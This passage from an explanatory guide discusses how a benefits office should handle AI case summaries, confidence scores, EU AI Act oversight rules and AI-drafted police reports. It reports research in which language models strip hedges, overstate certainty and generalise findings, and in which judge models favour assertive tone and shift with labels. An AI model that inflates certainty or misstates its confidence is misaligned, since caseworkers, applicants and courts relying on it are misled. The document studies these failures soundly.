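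This is a good answer when a fixed rule, such as the savings limit, decides the case and the office has to stand by the ground it gave. The answer is weaker when officials have discretion. If an office can give one hardship grant and has thirty eligible applicants, a model could write a respectable reason for refusing almost any of them, and disproving that reason might not change the outcome. The answer fails when the real cause was something the office had no right to consider, such as the applicant's nationality. She would then spend her appeal disputing her savings, and the tribunal might never learn the real cause.

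The American rule requires the actual reasons for a decision whether a person or a scoring system made it, so the law doesn't simply excuse human rationalising either. The rule is hard to enforce against people, though. A tribunal can question the caseworker, but it can't make him forget the stamp and decide the case afresh. An engineer can remove the stamp from the file and rerun the model twenty times in an afternoon, if the office has kept the file, the prompt and access to the same model.

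## What should go with an internal summary, and what should reach the outside reader?

The benefits office must decide which of its records to show the caseworker beside the summary and which to send the applicant with her letter. The caseworker and the applicant are in very different positions, and people who read the office's website are in a third.

| | Case summary | Refusal letter | Web page on savings |
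|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reader check it? | Yes, against the file | Only against her own papers | Only against the published rules |
| Whom can the reader ask? | Colleagues, the supplier, or the applicant | The office, usually by requesting a review | A helpline |
| How many people read it? | One or two | One | Thousands |
| Who pays for a mistake? | The applicant | The applicant | Anyone who acts on it |

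The applicant may lose her home if the text is wrong, but she can check very little of it. Most of the information about doubt should therefore go to the caseworker, who can check the text, along with enough time to use it, since the caseworker loses little if the text is wrong. A mistake on the web page can stop people from applying at all, and the office will never count these errors because those people leave no file. If 5,000 people read that all the money in an account counts as the holder's savings, and 2% of them are looking after money for somebody else, up to 100 people may decide not to apply.

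### A score for sorting files

A caseworker with a pile of summaries needs to know which ones to check first. For that, the order of the scores matters more than whether "90%" really means 90%. Suppose the office compares 1,000 summaries with the files and finds that 100 are wrong about savings:

| Model's score | Summaries | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97–100% | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 91–96% | 300 | 30 | 90% |
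| 86–90% | 150 | 30 | 80% |
| 80–85% | 50 | 30 | 40% |

These scores are poor as percentages, since most of the findings in the lowest band are wrong. But they separate right findings from wrong ones fairly well (AUC 0.81), and staff who know how the scores have performed can choose a cut-off. In the next table, we assume that whoever checks a file finds the mistake.

| Summaries to check | Files checked | Errors caught | Extra files per extra error |
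|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or lower | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
| 90% or lower | 200 | 60 | 5 |
| 96% or lower | 500 | 90 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |

Checking 200 files at random would catch about 20 errors, so using the score to choose them triples the number caught. Checking more files is worthwhile if p × H > c, where p is the chance that the summary is wrong, H is the harm from an undetected error and c is the cost of the check. If a check takes 15 minutes and costs £5, and a mistake costs an applicant £2,000 in rent, then even the safest band is worth checking, because p is 0.02 there and the expected harm is £40. On these figures the office should check every file, and the score only helps it decide which to check first when it is short of staff.

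The summary with "Confidence 92%" falls in the second band, so a cut-off at 90% would let it through. The model overlooked the letter on page 31, and it may give a file a high score because it has overlooked something. The office should therefore check every summary that points towards a refusal, whatever its score, and a random sample of the rest. A sample of 50 from the top band would contain only one error on average, but samples taken over a few months would show whether the band was still safe. The office also has to restart the record when it changes the model or the prompt.

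Real scores may sort less well than these, as they did when Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues had models grade students' answers. In that case, the office would gain much less.

The caseworker doesn't need to see the percentage. His screen could instead read "Of 300 past summaries with a score like this, 30 were wrong about savings", which is calibrated and harder to misread. A system can also use a score without showing it. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that answers questions using more than 4,000 World Bank reports. It uses a confidence threshold to decline questions when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, then gives the user a short reason and suggests how to rephrase the question. Interviews suggested that these refusals gave users a clearer idea of what the tool covered.

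### What suppliers will have to tell the office

The system's provider should help an office find all this out. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that help the deploying organisation interpret the output. The instructions must include the accuracy the provider found in testing, the metrics it used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people. A provider that knew its summaries were often wrong on files with disputed ownership would have to disclose this.

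Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article requires a confidence score on each output, and the information goes to the office, not the applicant. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the part of the Act that contains both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in areas such as public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an office that wants accuracy figures for savings findings should ask for them in the contract.

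### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so confidence in a judgment is different from the likelihood of an event. A score of "92%" on a summary doesn't distinguish between the two. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, treats them separately. Its 2015 version puts likelihood on a fixed seven-step scale, where "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

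The directive also tells analysts to distinguish their information from their assumptions and judgments. In that form, the caseworker's summary might read:

- Information: the March statement (page 14) shows £17,200.
- Assumption: all of this money belongs to the applicant.
- Judgment: her savings are very likely above £16,000.
- Confidence: low, because page 14 doesn't show who owns the money.

The second line would have helped him most, because it would have given him something to look for. The fourth is the easiest to fake, since a model can write "low" or "high" as easily as it wrote "92%". The office would do better to base that line on things a person or a simple program can verify, such as a missing document or two pages with different balances. The fixed scale works because analysts and their readers can learn it, but an applicant who gets one letter doesn't have that scale unless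 the letter includes it.

### From study to summary to web page

Doubt can also disappear as a text moves outwards. Suppose the office wants to tell tenants about some research on weekly benefit payments:

| Stage | Text | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Study | "Among 240 tenants in arrears in two cities, those paid weekly missed less rent over six months than those paid monthly." | |
| Staff summary | "Weekly payment reduces missed rent among tenants in arrears." | The numbers, the cities, the six months and the past tense |
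| Web page | "Weekly payments help you keep up with your rent. Ask us to switch." | The arrears, and any sign that this was a finding |

Each edit looks harmless, but the last version gives advice to people whom the study didn't cover.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted changes of this kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers called a conclusion generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, reported results in the present tense or recommended an action. The table gives the number of generalised conclusions per 100 medical abstracts:

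| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, though 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries had a generalised conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts.

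Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain generalised conclusions, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference. If 40 of 100 expert summaries had such a conclusion, 4.85 times the odds would mean 76 of 100 for the models. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Some may have been reasonable, but a reader who asked for a summary would still not have got what the study concluded.

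Those models are now old, and no direct replication seems to have appeared. The closest later test is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), by Belem, Wu and colleagues, which measured how certain a text sounds instead of how broadly it generalises. Models rewrote single sentences from research papers and radiology reports, and another model judged which version sounded more certain. The researchers had compared that model's judgments with those of 129 people. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote findings as news, it changed the certainty of 56% of them, raising it more often than lowering it. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%, also mostly upwards. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but it lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

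Models changed certainty less often when they rewrote whole documents than when they rewrote single sentences. Five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts, but only 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. The changes accumulated with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. This is a risk for any office that passes its text through a model at each stage.

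The two studies also give conflicting advice on temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0, the least random setting, and recommended it. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased changes in certainty. Telling the models to preserve certainty roughly balanced the rises and falls, but certainty still changed in about 40% of the rewritten findings.

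Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, directly compared an internal text with an external one. They had three models turn the same clinical notes into a handover summary for clinicians and a plain-language version for patients. For phrases in the notes such as "possible pneumonia", they checked whether each text that still mentioned the condition expressed the same degree of certainty.

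| Same certainty as the notes | For clinicians | For patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Prompt to keep uncertain wording | 56–63% | 43–48% |

Most of the changes turned a qualified statement into an unqualified one, so the patients, who had no access to the notes, would have received the less faithful text. The absolute figures deserve some caution because software did the matching. The test also doesn't measure doubt alone, since about a third of the phrases expressed confident absence, such as "no pneumonia".

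Outside readers may also take more from the same sentence. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people research conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople thought such unqualified claims applied more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points on a five-point scale) or than biomedical researchers did (by 0.48). A staff scientist could therefore approve a sentence that the public will read as a broader claim. One easy remedy may be to put conclusions in the past tense. Across all groups, this made them seem narrower and, if anything, slightly more credible, whereas "might" and "suggests" made them seem somewhat less credible.

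Models sometimes do as well as people. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 did about as well as experts at summarising a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. The study used only that one statement, and each model wrote each summary only once.

### Can another model catch the missing "may"?

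An office with hundreds of pages will want software to compare each draft with its source. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a useful checklist for this, including whether a summary presents a tentative claim as definite, leaves out words such as "may", or turns a preliminary finding into an established fact.

The checker is also a language model, and its verdict may depend on things other than the text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries and explain their choices. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, written by a single model, and the researchers changed only the labels, which attributed a summary to a language model or to older software. When the researchers gave the five models false labels and then revealed the true ones, the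 models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts on the same summaries.

Making one summary more assertive, without changing its facts, also raised its share of the verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. In roughly half to two thirds of their explanations, the judges then described the confident tone as a merit. The shift was slightly larger when the judges were asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first. This is a serious fault in a checker that is supposed to notice a missing "may", because removing that word also makes the text more assertive.

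Making the judges collect evidence before forming a preference worked best. They wrote notes with quotations, could not change them afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. These judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts when they learned the true labels, and the assertive tone shifted the results by at most 2 points. However, they called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties when they saw no labels. That was the right answer for paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the method would find a real mistake. The study reports no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

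This suggests that the benefits office should give the checker the source and the draft, but not the score, the author's name or a note that a manager has approved the text. The checker should quote the passage behind each claim before it gives a verdict, and an ordinary program can confirm that the quotation appears in the source. The office can also test the checker by removing "may" or "some" from 50 pages and counting how many of the changes it reports.

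### When the internal text reaches a court

A police report begins as an internal document, but prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges may later rely on it. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes tools such as Axon's Draft One, which writes a first draft from the audio of an officer's body camera. People often hedge when they talk, and a model may leave the hedges out. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges. If a witness says "I think, maybe, it was the taller one" and the report reads "the witness identified the taller man", lawyers who read the report will not see that the witness was unsure.

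California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, deals with such reports. Every law enforcement agency must have a policy under which an AI-assisted report:

- names each AI program and states that AI wrote the report fully or in part
- carries the signature of the officer, who confirms having reviewed it and that its facts are true

The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, and record who used the AI and which footage it drew on. This law requires the notice even when a human reviews the text, whereas the EU's labelling rule and California's own rule on messages to patients waive it in that case.

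The first draft is the more valuable part. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the draft should make it easier for defence lawyers and judges to see which parts of a report AI wrote and whether the officer corrected anything. Under the law, the draft is not the officer's statement, so a mistake in it doesn't count as something the officer said.

However, a draft can't show what the model left out, so a lawyer needs the recording to find that. Stanley adds a reason to look for omissions. A company that sells both the drafting software and other police equipment has an interest in how reports describe that equipment. Section 13663 doesn't require agencies to keep the prompt or the model's settings, so it may be impossible to generate the draft again. It does require them to keep the draft, but other rules about evidence determine who may see it.

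Police practice is still changing. Mcwhinney (2026) reports in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that the San Diego police banned AI-written reports earlier in 2026 but by July were looking for a program to help write them. In Arizona, the Maricopa County prosecutor's office emailed police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives, according to Grigg (2026) in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*.

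A benefits summary can reach outside readers in the same way if the applicant appeals, so the office should keep its records on the assumption that she, her adviser or a tribunal will read them.

### What the benefits office should do

The office should keep on file:

- the forty pages exactly as the model received them, with the prompt, the model version and the settings
- the original summary, including its score and reason
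- the caseworker's own dated note of his reasons, written before the model drafts the letter
- the model's first draft of the letter and the version the office sent
- the outcome of any later check or review, which also goes into the record of how reliable the scores are

The caseworker should see the summary in its four parts, with a link to page 14 and the record for similar scores. He should also see a list of the pages that the summary doesn't cite, with a line about each, such as "Page 31: letter from the applicant's sister about money in the account". A program can easily make this list, and a caseworker can read it in a minute. He shouldn't see a draft refusal until he has made his decision.

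With that list in front of him, he would probably open page 31, subtract the £3,000 and find that the applicant has £14,200. If he accepted the sister's letter, there would be no refusal. But he may still miss it, or the office may want proof. A refusal should then give the applicant what she needs to find the mistake herself:

> We cannot pay you because we counted your savings as £17,200, and you must have less than £16,000 to qualify. The figure comes from your March bank statement. We assumed that all the money in the account is yours. Money that belongs to someone else does not count, so if some of it is not yours, please tell us whose it is and send any proof you have. We used AI to summarise your file and draft this letter, but a caseworker made the decision. You can ask us for the summary and a copy of your file.

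The letter should also give every other ground for the refusal, such as missing proof of residence, along with the deadline for a review and the name and number of someone who can change the decision. The sentence about the assumption matters most because it contains the rule she may not know and the fact only she and her sister know for certain.

### Should the letter give the score?

There is a respectable case for printing the score. The office has information about how doubtful its finding is, and the applicant has the most to lose if the finding is wrong. A score of 60% might encourage her to ask for a review. An office that had to print its scores might also hesitate to refuse anyone at 60%, which would be good.

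If the score is low, the office should settle the doubt before it writes to the applicant. A high score may discourage people from challenging a refusal that rests on a wrong summary. In the office's record, 30 of the 300 summaries marked 91–96% were wrong. If all 300 had led to refusals, those 30 people would have seen much the same score as the other 270. The caseworker can use scores to rank cases, but the applicant has only one case. She may also take the score to mean that somebody has checked, as one of Warren and colleagues' interviewees did with a very confident system. Once the caseworker has read the file and decided, the score describes the earlier summary, not his decision.

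On balance, the letter is better without the score. The office can publish the results of its random checks on its website, since they describe the whole process rather than one person's claim. If the applicant asks for her file, it should include the score along with everything else, because an adviser or a tribunal can compare the score with the office's record and ask why nobody opened page 31.
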